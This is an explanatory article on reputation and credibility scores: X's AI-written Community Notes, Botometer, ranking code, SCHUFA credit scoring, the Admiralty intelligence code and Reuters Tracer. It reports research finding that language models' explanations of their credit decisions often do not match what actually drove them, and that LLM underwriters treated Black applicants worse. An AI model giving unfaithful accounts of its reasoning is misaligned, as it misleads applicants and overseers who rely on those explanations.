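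The Community Writer has become the main author of Community Notes. By R Street's count, AI accounts wrote 12.7% of notes in March 2026. In June the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of the notes that contributors could rate and 52% of those that reached Helpful status. On 42% of posts with a Helpful note, only AI had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the AI note good enough. It could also mean that few people looked at the post closely enough to write one.

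SpaceXAI trained parts of the Community Writer on contributors' past ratings, so the program learns to write notes that raters approve of. This should make the notes clear and neutral, but if raters approved of notes containing a plausible error, the program would learn to repeat it. It now writes most of the visible notes, so anything it consistently misses or gets wrong affects much of the platform.

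Before the Community Writer drafts anything, a model predicts whether the post will eventually get a Helpful note, also drawing on the author's followers, verification status and earlier notes. In the largest stream of candidate posts, only 17% pass this stage. An author who has received notes before may therefore be checked more often, which could lead to more notes, while a newcomer's post making the same false claim goes unchecked. Miller and colleagues do not report how much the author's record affects the prediction.

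In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to human contributors' ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### Meta's version

Meta's Community Notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. A contributor's ratings begin to count after the first ten. By September 2026 the feature had fully launched only in the United States, and Meta was testing it in 16 Latin American countries.

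A note does not reduce a post's reach, so a mistaken note harms the author less than a hidden penalty would. The author can also ask for different contributors to review the note, but it stays up in the meantime. Meta does not describe a similar review for contributors who believe the system has misjudged their viewpoint.

Outsiders can check much less of Meta's system than of X's. Meta says it is still working out how best to share information about its notes. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, X's open data made the comment's analysis possible, including the finding that notes appear slowly.

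### Bot scores and the people they mislabelled

Researchers at Indiana University launched Botometer in 2014 as BotOrNot. It scored Twitter accounts on whether they appeared to be automated, whereas Community Notes scores how people rate. Its developers trained a classifier on accounts that people had already labelled as human or automated, using more than 1,000 features, including posting times, language, profile details and contacts. Anyone could enter an account name and get a score. Many researchers chose a threshold, counted every account above it as a bot, and published the result as the share of bots in a political debate.

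Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested automatic bot detection in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*. Over three months, they collected Botometer scores for 4,134 English- and German-language accounts in five groups, three known to be bots and two known to be people. Botometer labelled some people as bots and missed some bots, and it was less precise in German. Scores also changed over time, so an account could count as human one week and as a bot another. Even very cautious thresholds did not solve the problem.

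"The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research" (2020) concluded that most social science studies using Botometer, a tool that scores how likely a Twitter account is to be a bot, would unknowingly count many people as bots. The problem is worse in an ordinary debate, where few accounts are bots and so a larger share of those flagged are people. Botometer's developers had added a second score that took an estimated base rate of bots into account, but it was reliable only if that estimate was right for the accounts being studied.

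The false positives could also distort political arguments. A researcher who mistook a party's enthusiastic supporters for bots would conclude that the party's support was artificial, and the supporters would have no practical way to correct the published bot count.

Botometer lost its source of data in 2023, when Twitter ended free access for researchers. Its successor, Botometer X, offers stored scores based on data from before that change, so it cannot assess newer accounts. Language models have also made automated accounts harder to recognize. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer, who worked on Botometer, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found the accounts because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's standard refusals. Software for detecting AI-written text could not reliably distinguish these accounts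 from those run by people.

No public score has replaced Botometer. Platforms use private systems to look for fake accounts. Since November 2025, X has also shown users some of the evidence, including the country an account appears to operate from. Travel or a virtual private network can make that location wrong, but readers can weigh it against other clues instead of accepting a single number.

### Reputation in the ranking code

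In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that chose posts for users' feeds. One component, Tweepcred, calculated a reputation score from 0 to 100 for each account. It used PageRank, which Google's founders developed for web pages and in which a link from an important page counts for more than one from an obscure page. Tweepcred applied this method to connections between accounts. The score also depended on the account's age and whether Twitter had verified, restricted or suspended it. Tweepcred lowered the score of accounts that followed many others but had few followers.

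These signals can help identify spam, but they measure prominence more than honesty. A celebrity who spreads rumours could have a high score, while an eyewitness who has just joined to post a video would start with a low one.

By default, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the ranking score of a paying subscriber's post by four for readers who followed the author and by two for other readers. Even with the code, outsiders could not calculate how much an account's reputation affected its reach, because Twitter withheld the trained models and the data.

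When X published its ranking code in January 2026, it said it had removed every hand-built feature and most fixed rules, and now relied mainly on a model based on Grok. The model uses a reader's past behaviour to predict whether they will like, repost or reply to a post, and whether they will block, mute or report its author. X then combines these predictions into one score for the post.

An author's reputation can still affect the result, because the model can learn which authors readers tend to like or block. But the model weighs reputation implicitly, so there is no separate score that an account holder could ask to see or correct.

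## Credit scores: SCHUFA in Germany and models that underwrite loans

In March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, published the points behind its new credit score, so anyone who knows their own data can recalculate the result. Social platforms, by contrast, hide most of the scores they give accounts. Credit scores are also checked against whether people repay, so SCHUFA's score is a good test of how much openness can help the people being scored.

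### What SCHUFA holds and who uses it

SCHUFA is a private company, founded in 1927 so that businesses could share what they knew about customers' payments. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv), it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. Around 11,000 companies, including banks, shops, phone companies and energy suppliers, can retrieve the data (Jäger, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, 2026). Landlords also often ask applicants for a SCHUFA report. SCHUFA does not need a person's consent to collect the data.

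A SCHUFA file typically lists addresses, current accounts, credit cards, loans, leases, unpaid bills and the credit checks that companies have made. It does not cover income or employment, according to Expatica's guide for foreign residents. Banks often check income and spending themselves, so they don't always rely on the SCHUFA score alone. A low score can still prevent someone from getting a loan, a flat or a phone contract, or force them to pay in advance when they shop online.

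For years SCHUFA calculated six separate scores for different industries and showed consumers a seventh, the "Basisscore". Huertas notes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the Basisscore did not match the scores creditors used. A person could see an excellent Basisscore and still be unable to tell why a company had refused them.

### Two rulings on automated scores

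On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA's scoring in case C-634/21. The outcome depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A credit bureau can argue that the bank makes the loan decision, but the bank cannot fully explain a score it did not calculate. The court addressed this by treating the score itself as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, as Basic Thinking (2023) reported. Huertas sets out three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get a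 human review, give their side and contest the result.

The consumer federation vzbv complains in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) that nobody has defined "draws strongly" for general use. Applicants cannot see how a lender uses a score, so they cannot know whether the stricter rules apply to them. A regional court in Bamberg found that SCHUFA's score strongly guides banks, but that judgment settled only one claimant's case. vzbv wants the law to presume that a score is decisive unless the company using it shows otherwise.

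The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked the bureau for her score, she received one that showed excellent creditworthiness, according to the SAFE Finance Blog. She went to the data protection authority and then to court to find out what the bureau had told the phone company. The bureau said the details were trade secrets.

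The court sided with the customer on February 27, 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes what an explanation must contain. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. One suitable way is to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

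### Twelve criteria and 999 points

SCHUFA introduced its new score on March 17, 2026. It calls the change voluntary, but Huertas reports that commentators thought the two rulings had made more openness unavoidable. The score runs from 100 to 999 points and is meant to replace the six industry scores, so that consumers and companies see the same number.

The transition is slow. SCHUFA reports that about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have adopted the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026 and has given the rest until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. Until then, a person may check their new score but be refused by a company that still uses an old one.

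The table combines SCHUFA's pages on the individual criteria with Jäger's list, which covers the three criteria on revolving credit, new instalment loans and remaining terms. The middle column gives selected steps.

| Criterion | Fewest points | Steps in between | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100: just settled | 135 after one year, 152 after two | 264: none |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0: under 3 months | 3 from three months, 12 from one year, 18 with no contract, 23 at four years, 49 at ten | 69: 20 years |
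| Age of oldest credit card | 0: under 6 months | 14 after six months, 23 after one year, 24 with no card, 59 after five years, 74 after ten | 81: 15 years |
| Time at current address | 0: under 7 months | 6 from seven months, 63 at ten years, 75 at fifteen | 94: 20 years |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0: under 1 year | – | 36: over 2 years, or none |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0: three or more | 44 for two, 82 for one | 117: none |
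| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0: four or more | 40 for three, 71 for two | 99: none or one |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0: three or more | – | 66: none |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0: over 6 years | – | 61: up to 3 years, or no loan |
| Status of instalment loans | 0: still open or ended badly | 9 with no loan | 19: repaid |
| Mortgage | 0: none | – | 55: has or guarantees one |
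| Identity check | 0: none reported | – | 38: reported |

The maximum points add up to 999. Expatica lists the classes as "outstanding" from 776 points, "good" from 709, "acceptable" from 642 and "sufficient" below that.

SCHUFA gives no score to anyone with an unpaid default and tells the company making the inquiry only that a default exists. A company may report an undisputed bill as a default after at least two written reminders if it has warned the customer and four weeks have passed since the first reminder.

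For people who do get a score, their record of defaults can change it by 164 points (from 100 to 264). How long they have had their bank contract, credit card and address can together change it by more, 244 points.

Some of the scoring steps can seem perverse, such as the points people lose when they get their first credit card. Someone without a card gets 24 points because, SCHUFA says, there is no credit risk. They lose those points on the day they get their first card. If it is their only application in the past year, they also lose 35 points for the inquiry, for a total of 59. It takes at least two years for the card's age to earn them more than 24 points. The rule may still predict defaults correctly, since nobody yet knows how a new cardholder will handle the credit.

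SCHUFA's coverage rules also favour people who deal with banks. SCHUFA says it scores everyone who has or has had a bank contract, however recent. People who have never had one get a score only after SCHUFA has had them on file for six months, and SCHUFA warns companies that this score is based on little information.

### Two people who have always paid

Two hypothetical people have never missed a payment. One is a 22-year-old man who moved to Germany four months ago. When he arrived, he opened a current account with an overdraft and signed a phone contract. A month or two later he ordered furniture on account, so two companies outside banking have checked his credit. He has no credit card or loan. The other is a 50-year-old woman who bought her flat with a mortgage 15 years ago. She has had the same bank for over 20 years and the same credit card for over 15, and has never taken out an instalment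 loan.

| Criterion | Newcomer, 22 | Settled, 50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | 264 | 0 |
| Oldest bank contract | 3 | 69 | 66 |
| Oldest credit card | 24 | 81 | 57 |
| Current address | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Revolving credit | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Account and card inquiries | 82 | 117 | 35 |
| Other inquiries | 71 | 99 | 28 |
| New instalment loans | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Remaining term | 61 | 61 | 0 |
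| Status of instalment loans | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Mortgage | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Identity check | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| **Total** | **654** | **970** | **316** |

His score is rated "acceptable" and hers "outstanding". Of the gap between them, 198 points, or nearly two-thirds, come from the three criteria that give more points as time passes. Another 63 come from inquiries that he could hardly avoid when setting up a household, and 55 come from her mortgage.

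A default would not close the gap. If she had once ignored a bill until the company reported it, and had settled it two years ago, she would lose 112 points and still have 858. That score is "outstanding" and 204 points higher than that of the newcomer who has paid every bill.

According to Jäger, SCHUFA says it does not use age as a criterion. But its rules on duration reintroduce much of the effect of age, because a 22-year-old cannot have held a credit card for 15 years.

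The newcomer's position improves quickly. If he stays at the same address for another year and applies for nothing, the inquiries no longer count, his account reaches the 12-point step, and his address earns at least 6 points. He would then have at least 732 points and rank as "good".

### The complaints and SCHUFA's reply

vzbv reviewed cases that people brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. One man said he had more than €300,000 in ready money and no debts, yet scored 695. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA treated the normal circumstances of his age as risk factors. Others had lost points for switching banks to avoid fees, or asked what their home had to do with their finances.

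The federation warns that its staff selected especially striking cases, which don't indicate how common such problems are among people seeking advice or in the population. The cases still show what kinds of problem occur. Savings are not among the twelve criteria, so the case of the man with €300,000 doesn't show a calculation error, but it does show that the score can leave out the fact that matters most to a person's ability to repay. A bank can ask him about his savings, while an online shop is less likely to.

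Other cases concern correcting errors. One man asked SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address and was told to supply a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for. Another asked in April for information and a correction, and had received no answer by early May. A third asked for a review of his score and was told only that it was correct and could not be changed.

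In response to the charge that its scores are unfair to the young, SCHUFA told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score and that scores can rise fast. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that a consumer advice centre also considers the charge only partly true. SCHUFA's figure shows that being young does not guarantee a bad score, but not whether the remaining third deserve theirs. Judging that would require knowing how many of them go on to default.

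SCHUFA says that 83% of people stay in the same class under the new system, while 9% move up and 8% move down, most often from "outstanding" to "good". It also says that inquiries now have a weight of about 20%, half their weight in the previous bank score. This is consistent with the point table, where the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points. According to SCHUFA, several inquiries within 28 days now count as one, so someone who compares credit cards for a week is no longer marked down for each comparison.

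SCHUFA says its statistics show that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. This may well be true of the group, but vzbv's objection is about the individual, who may have moved for a better job, and about the incentives. Someone who puts off a move to protect their score does not become any better at paying bills. SCHUFA's own advice encourages some adjustments of this kind, such as keeping financial products for the long term and taking out one large loan instead of several small ones.

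### Section 37a and what a published formula leaves open

Since November 20, 2026, SCHUFA has been legally required to disclose what most influences a person's score (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). The new rules are in section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. vzbv describes the section as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, with requirements on transparency and on which data a bureau may use. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

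A 2024 draft of section 37a would have banned the use of bank account information and several kinds of data with no direct link to payment, but the bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed. In June 2026, after the final version of the section had appeared in the official gazette, vzbv was still asking how the law would stop data unrelated to payment from unfairly disadvantaging people, how it would provide for hardship cases, and whether it would cover every external credit score.

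A published formula meets much of what the court asked for in C-203/22. The newcomer can see which data SCHUFA used, work out what would change the result, and prove it if SCHUFA has added up his points wrongly. With no recent inquiries, for example, he would have 717 points and be in the next class up.

Recalculation does not help when the data are wrong. About a quarter of the responses to an earlier vzbv appeal concerned incorrect data, although the sample was not representative. One woman in Berlin had a negative entry from a phone company, though she said she had no contract with it. SCHUFA cited the debt collector's report, and neither the collector nor the phone company answered her. By contrast, Kayser-Bril reports in *This man had his credit score changed from C to A+* that a man in Hanover got another bureau, CRIF Bürgel, to raise his score from C to A+ with a few emails. He had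 learned of the score only because an electricity supplier turned him down and gave it as the reason.

The formula also does not include each company's threshold, so the newcomer knows he has 654 points but not whether the phone company requires 600 or 700.

The point tables also do not show whether the points are justified. SCHUFA says that tests by its corporate customers confirmed the score's accuracy. To check this, an outsider would need each group's default rate at each score. If newcomers with 654 points defaulted less often than older people with the same score, the score would be too harsh on newcomers even if it were well calibrated overall. SCHUFA keeps historical payment data for testing the new score but does not include it when people request a copy of their own data, according to Stegmüller in *SCHUFA*.

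SCHUFA also sells other products besides the new score. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that banks could buy a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights, and that SCHUFA planned more special scores. Companies could also buy summary data from a pool of up to 40 items, such as the number of a person's loans and the size of their debts. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary by the trade publication IT Finanzmagazin, which had praised the new score, accepts that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 loan, but objects that SCHUFA had promised complete transparency. SCHUFA rejected the accusation, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

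The Austrian phone customer had the same problem, seeing a good score while the company acted on something else. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was also hearing a case on the SCHUFA score in October 2026 (Hartmann, 2026, *Schufa*).

### Why thin files produce worse scores

A lender that wants to go beyond twelve criteria can use machine learning, which finds patterns in the records of past borrowers. Automated, algorithm-based credit checks are a growing trend in German consumer lending, according to an expert report published by vzbv (2024). A machine-learning model can draw on hundreds of details, and its supporters hope that it will recognize good borrowers whom a simple score overlooks, especially people with thin files, meaning short or sparse credit records.

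How much a better model can help depends on why their scores are wrong. Suppose half of all applicants are low-risk, with a 4% chance of default, and half are high-risk, with a 20% chance. A score puts people with long records in the right group 90% of the time, but people with thin files only 60% of the time. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance of default is at most 10%.

| | Long record | Thin file |
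|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of those scored as low-risk | 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6% | 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4% |
| Estimated risk of those scored as high-risk | 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.4% | 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 20% = 13.6% |

The lender accepts 90% of the low-risk applicants with long records and nobody with a thin file, although both groups are equally reliable and every estimate in the table is perfectly calibrated. The noise pulls the risk estimates for all thin-file applicants towards the average, which is too risky for this lender. If the lender accepted risks of up to 14%, the same noise would help them, and all would get loans.

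In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers. The main cause was the limited information in those borrowers' credit files, and a better-fitting model would do little to fix it. They estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates.

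More flexible models can widen some gaps between groups of borrowers. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. Using data that thin-file borrowers do have, such as rent payments, may therefore help them more than a more flexible model would, though neither would solve the selective labels problem.

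### Language models as underwriters

A large language model can assess a loan application without training on loan records. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked models from three companies whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

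The models recommended denying Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was widest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in that experiment, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. The remedy may not work elsewhere either, since a similar instruction backfired in the urn experiment by Arnold and colleagues. A lender would have to repeat the test with its own model and instructions whenever either changed.

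In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri, Juhasz and colleagues tested whether language models can explain their credit decisions. They compared the models with LightGBM, a standard machine-learning program, at predicting loan defaults. They used a statistical method to estimate how much each detail of an application contributed to a prediction, then asked the language models to explain their predictions. The language models identified important signs of financial risk, but their explanations often did not match these estimates.

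Such an explanation could fail the standard in C-203/22, which requires an account of the procedure actually applied, even though a refused applicant would probably find it clear and convincing. An applicant can check an explanation based on SCHUFA's point table by adding up twelve numbers, but would need access to a language model and many repeated trials to find out whether its stated reason had affected the decision.

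## Grading unverified reports in intelligence and newsrooms

An intelligence officer who hears of an attack planned for tomorrow must decide how far to believe the report before anyone can check it, and so must an editor who sees the first posts about an explosion. Armies have long graded each report with a short code. Newsrooms rely mostly on journalists' judgment, although the news agency Reuters built software to help.

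### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO forces still use it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. An analyst, who is often not the officer who graded the report, then uses the grade to decide how much weight to give it.

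The letter reflects how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number depends on whether other sources confirm the report and whether it fits what is already known. F and 6, which are not the lowest grades, mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, as with a new informant or a report unlike anything seen before.

Under military doctrine, officers should judge the letter (the source's reliability) and the number (the report's credibility) separately, because a reliable source can be deceived and even a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. Separate grades also preserve conflicts that the analyst ought to know about, such as an A5, which means that an excellent source has reported something improbable.

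In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true if it carried only a letter or only a number. The table gives their average answers.

| Source reliability | Average | Information credibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
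| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | – | 6: cannot be judged | – |

### One grade, many readings

The captains' answers varied widely around the averages. Answers for "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%, and those for "not usually reliable" from 15% to 70%. Samet had already excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so the disagreement among all the officers may have been even wider.

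The captains agreed much more closely on the order of the grades. When they assigned probabilities to the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the rank correlation between pairs of captains averaged 0.89. An analyst can therefore learn from the code which of two reports a colleague considers better, but not how likely the colleague thinks either is to be true.

Reports with conflicting grades are harder to rank. The captains gave an average of 75% to E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, and only 38% to A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source. Overall, a one-step drop in credibility mattered about as much as a two-step drop in reliability.

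The wording of the question can reverse that preference. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed combinations of grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. The analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, but A5 as more trustworthy, although both questions were about the information and not its source. In a group of 175 people outside the profession, participants also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings did not clearly differ between the two. A model trained on "trust" ratings might therefore rank the same reports differently from one trained on accuracy ratings.

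### How the two scales collapse into one

Officers seldom use most of the 36 possible grades. Samet describes a 1968 study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from an Army field exercise. Fewer than half the reports had ratings. Of the ratings given, 87% paired a letter and number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

Reliable sources do tend to send credible reports, so some clustering is natural. But evidence suggests that officers also infer one grade from the other. Samet told the 37 captains one half of a grade and asked how likely each value of the other half was. Ten treated the two as independent, and the other 27 considered matching grades the most likely. Twenty-four of the 37 said they could not truly judge the two separately. Kelly and colleagues cite research suggesting that the source grade mainly influences the content grade, rather than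 the reverse.

Irwin and Mandel, who reviewed the code's problems in 2019, suggest that B2 is also popular because officers can use it to mark a report as valuable without looking overconfident or uncritical.

Conflicting grades might also be harder to interpret consistently. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked analysts to judge the same grades twice. The analysts' answers changed less for matching grades, such as A1, than for conflicting ones, such as A5. However, the study's scoring rule tended to give lower errors to answers near the ends of the scale, where answers for A1 usually fall. Kelly and colleagues, who include Mandel, used a different rule and found the smallest errors for partly conflicting grades, such as A3. They found the same when they reanalysed the 2023 data, and now consider the evidence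 inconclusive.

It isn't obvious that the two judgments should be fully independent. The Army manual that Samet used defined the number as the probability that a report is true given all other available information, and the source's record is surely relevant to that. But the record may then count twice. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time about yes-or-no questions, and nothing else favours either answer. The odds that its report is true are 4 to 1. If the officer gives the report a better number because the source is good, and the analyst then adjusts for the letter as well, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

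Samet recommended replacing the code with a single probability that includes the source's record, and 21 of the 37 captains favoured a single scale. This would stop analysts from double counting, but it would also hide the conflict in a report graded A5. Another option is to describe the source and content more precisely. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories. Kelly and colleagues mention a scheme by Icard that combines three types of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three types of content (true, indeterminate or false). This scheme would distinguish liars from people who make honest mistakes, who might both get a D under the Admiralty code.

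### What a model would learn from past grades

An agency could train a model on old reports and their grades to imitate its officers. If its archive resembled the ratings from the 1968 exercise, a program that graded every report B2 would match the officers 74% of the time without reading anything. A program that was given the letter and picked the number of the same rank (1 for A, 2 for B, and so on) would get the number right 87% of the time. High agreement with past grades would therefore be weak evidence that a model could assess a report's content.

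The model would also learn the habit that the doctrine warns against. If officers had usually marked true reports from D sources down to 4, the model would give a 4 to the next report from an informant with a poor record, even if it deserved a 2. Its errors would be hardest to notice in the rare cases where the two grades should differ, which are also the cases where separate grades are most useful.

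More careful instructions may not fix the training data. In a follow-up study that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's official answer about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% on credibility. A flow diagram that led them through the decision did not improve their ratings.

An agency could instead train the model on whether reports later proved true, so that its grades are checked against outcomes. But many reports are never confirmed or refuted, and a warning can change the outcome, as when a camp strengthens its defences and the enemy calls off the attack. The selective labels problem also arises, because an agency that ignores low-graded informants will seldom find out which of them were right.

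### AI in intelligence work: proposals and secrecy

Computers have handled these grades for decades, although officers still chose them in the early systems. The 1968 ratings came from an exercise with the Army's Tactical Operations System, an early computer system for battlefield information, and Samet's research was meant to improve the data entered into such systems.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysing publicly available information, describes language models that write search queries, pull details from text, combine sources and draft reports. The survey reports substantial evidence of their practical value, but argues that responsible use also requires validated reliability, a record of where information came from, ethical safeguards and human oversight.

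A tool like this filters sources even if it never assigns a grade, because it determines what is searched for and what goes into the draft. The record of origins is especially important for the number 1, "confirmed by other sources", because copies of a single online rumour could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) is more speculative. The researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot how armies might use it. For intelligence analysis, Copilot's suggestions were finding patterns in large amounts of data, predicting threats, summarizing reports and translating messages. Its answer also listed possible sources, including human informants and intercepted signals, which the researchers called a well-known generic list. These suggestions don't show that any army uses Copilot for these tasks.

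Neither paper shows that an intelligence service has put AI in charge of grading informants. Such systems may exist, but secrecy makes it hard to learn how many there are, what data they use or how often they are wrong. To measure the systems' errors, an outsider would need the informants' records and the later evidence about their reports, which agencies have strong reasons to protect.

### Reuters Tracer

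By 2016, Reuters journalists were using a system called Reuters Tracer to find and assess breaking news on Twitter. Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2017) report in *Reuters Tracer* that it took in about 12 million tweets a day, roughly 2% of the total. Half came from a random sample and half from a stream selected with 376 keywords and 4,993 accounts that Reuters journalists had helped to choose.

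Tracer first discarded about 78% of the tweets as spam, advertising, chatter and other noise. It then searched for groups of three tweets with similar content and treated each new group as a possible event. This produced about 16,000 groups a day, and Tracer classified about 6,700 of them as potentially newsworthy.

Tracer calculated a veracity score from −1 to 1 for each event. For small clusters, the score depended mainly on where the story came from. The program traced retweets to the original post and links to the pages they led to. If there were neither, it searched for the earliest tweet about the event. A story that began on a satirical site such as The Onion would probably get a low score.

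As the cluster grew, Tracer also used people's reactions, such as "this is a hoax", "is this real?" or "just confirmed". Liu and colleagues describe this stage as a debate that the more credible side wins. Chua, who worked at Reuters when it built Tracer, recalls that the team also built networks of experts in each field and tracked whether they supported, questioned or debunked a claim.

The Admiralty code is based on the idea that a credible source is not always right. Liu and colleagues learned the same lesson from celebrities and news media, which sometimes fall for rumours. Yet Tracer combined the evidence about source and content into one score. Journalists saw this score as a row of five dots, where four or five green dots meant true, three yellow dots meant suspicious, and one or two red dots meant false. The developers had divided the scale into five equal parts, and acknowledged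 that they needed a better method.

#### How accurate it was

Tracer used separate models to judge whether a story was newsworthy and whether it was true. Liu and colleagues trained the newsworthiness model on a year of tweets from 31 official news accounts. They described the veracity model in an earlier paper, where they tested it on a balanced mix of true stories and false rumours. Rumours were much rarer in the daily feed, so they ran a new test on live clusters.

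Two people checked 100 clusters that Tracer had labelled newsworthy, 100 it had labelled partly newsworthy and 100 with a veracity score below zero. The table shows the results for the first two groups, using zero as the threshold between true and false.

| Tracer's label | Share that was true | Precision of "true" verdicts at 3 tweets | Precision at 30 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 99% | 98% | 99% |
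| Partly newsworthy | 91% | 96% | 97% |

The figures for newsworthy stories are less impressive than they sound, because a program that called every story in that group true would have been right 99% of the time. Tracer's contribution is clearer for the partly newsworthy stories, where it reduced the share of accepted stories that were false from 9% to 3 or 4%.

Tracer's warnings were less dependable. When a cluster had only three tweets, 63% of those Tracer flagged as rumours were false, so more than a third of the warnings concerned stories that were true or probably true. Because rumours were so rare, a warning is still a useful prompt for a journalist to check a story, but it would be a poor reason to discard one.

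The test may also have been easier than real use, because Liu and colleagues replaced any story if the two checkers could not decide whether it was true. An editor would most want help with those stories.

Tracer flagged only about 65 to 75% of the clusters about famous fake stories from the 2016 US election. Verified users had spread some of the stories, and the software sometimes put true and false reports on similar topics in the same cluster.

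Tracer's main advantage was speed. On September 1, 2016, it produced a headline about a reported explosion at a SpaceX facility eight minutes before Reuters sent its own alert. The headline began with the words "Awaiting verification".

In the newsroom, a journalist decided what to do with such a headline. Thomson Reuters also sent financial clients an automated feed of disaster headlines, averaging 101 a day, with no human review. Liu and colleagues say they selected events for this feed by topic, novelty, scale and location, but they do not list the veracity score among the filters.

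### Chua's proposal for a readable trail

In November 2026, after errors from The Ballot Brief had appeared in chatbots' answers, Chua proposed having AI follow a fact-checker's procedure. An editor would specify perhaps 15 steps and ask the model for the result of each, rather than asking it whether a site was trustworthy. The model might look up when the site was founded, how many people work there and what their credentials are, which sites it links to and which link to it, whether it has a corrections policy, and whether its coverage has caused major controversies.

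The model would leave a record that people could read. If it rejected a good local site, an editor could see that the site had lost points for its small staff and decide whether that was fair. With a single score like Tracer's five dots, the editor would have to guess why the site was rejected.

Chua had already tried a similar method for checking the reasoning in news stories, and reports that it worked remarkably well, if slowly. Chua's idea for checking sites comes without a complete list of steps or any test results. Some evidence suggests that written rules can help. Wilde and colleagues report that refining the guidelines for classifying sources in NewsBench raised agreement between human experts from 0.74 to 0.82, and that agreement was 0.83 in the final test. But those experts were identifying types of source, which is easier than deciding whether a site deserves trust.

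The trail would be useful only if it recorded what the model found, not just a convincing explanation. A safer design would save the evidence for each step, such as a copy of the corrections page, and let ordinary software add up the points, so that another person could repeat the check.

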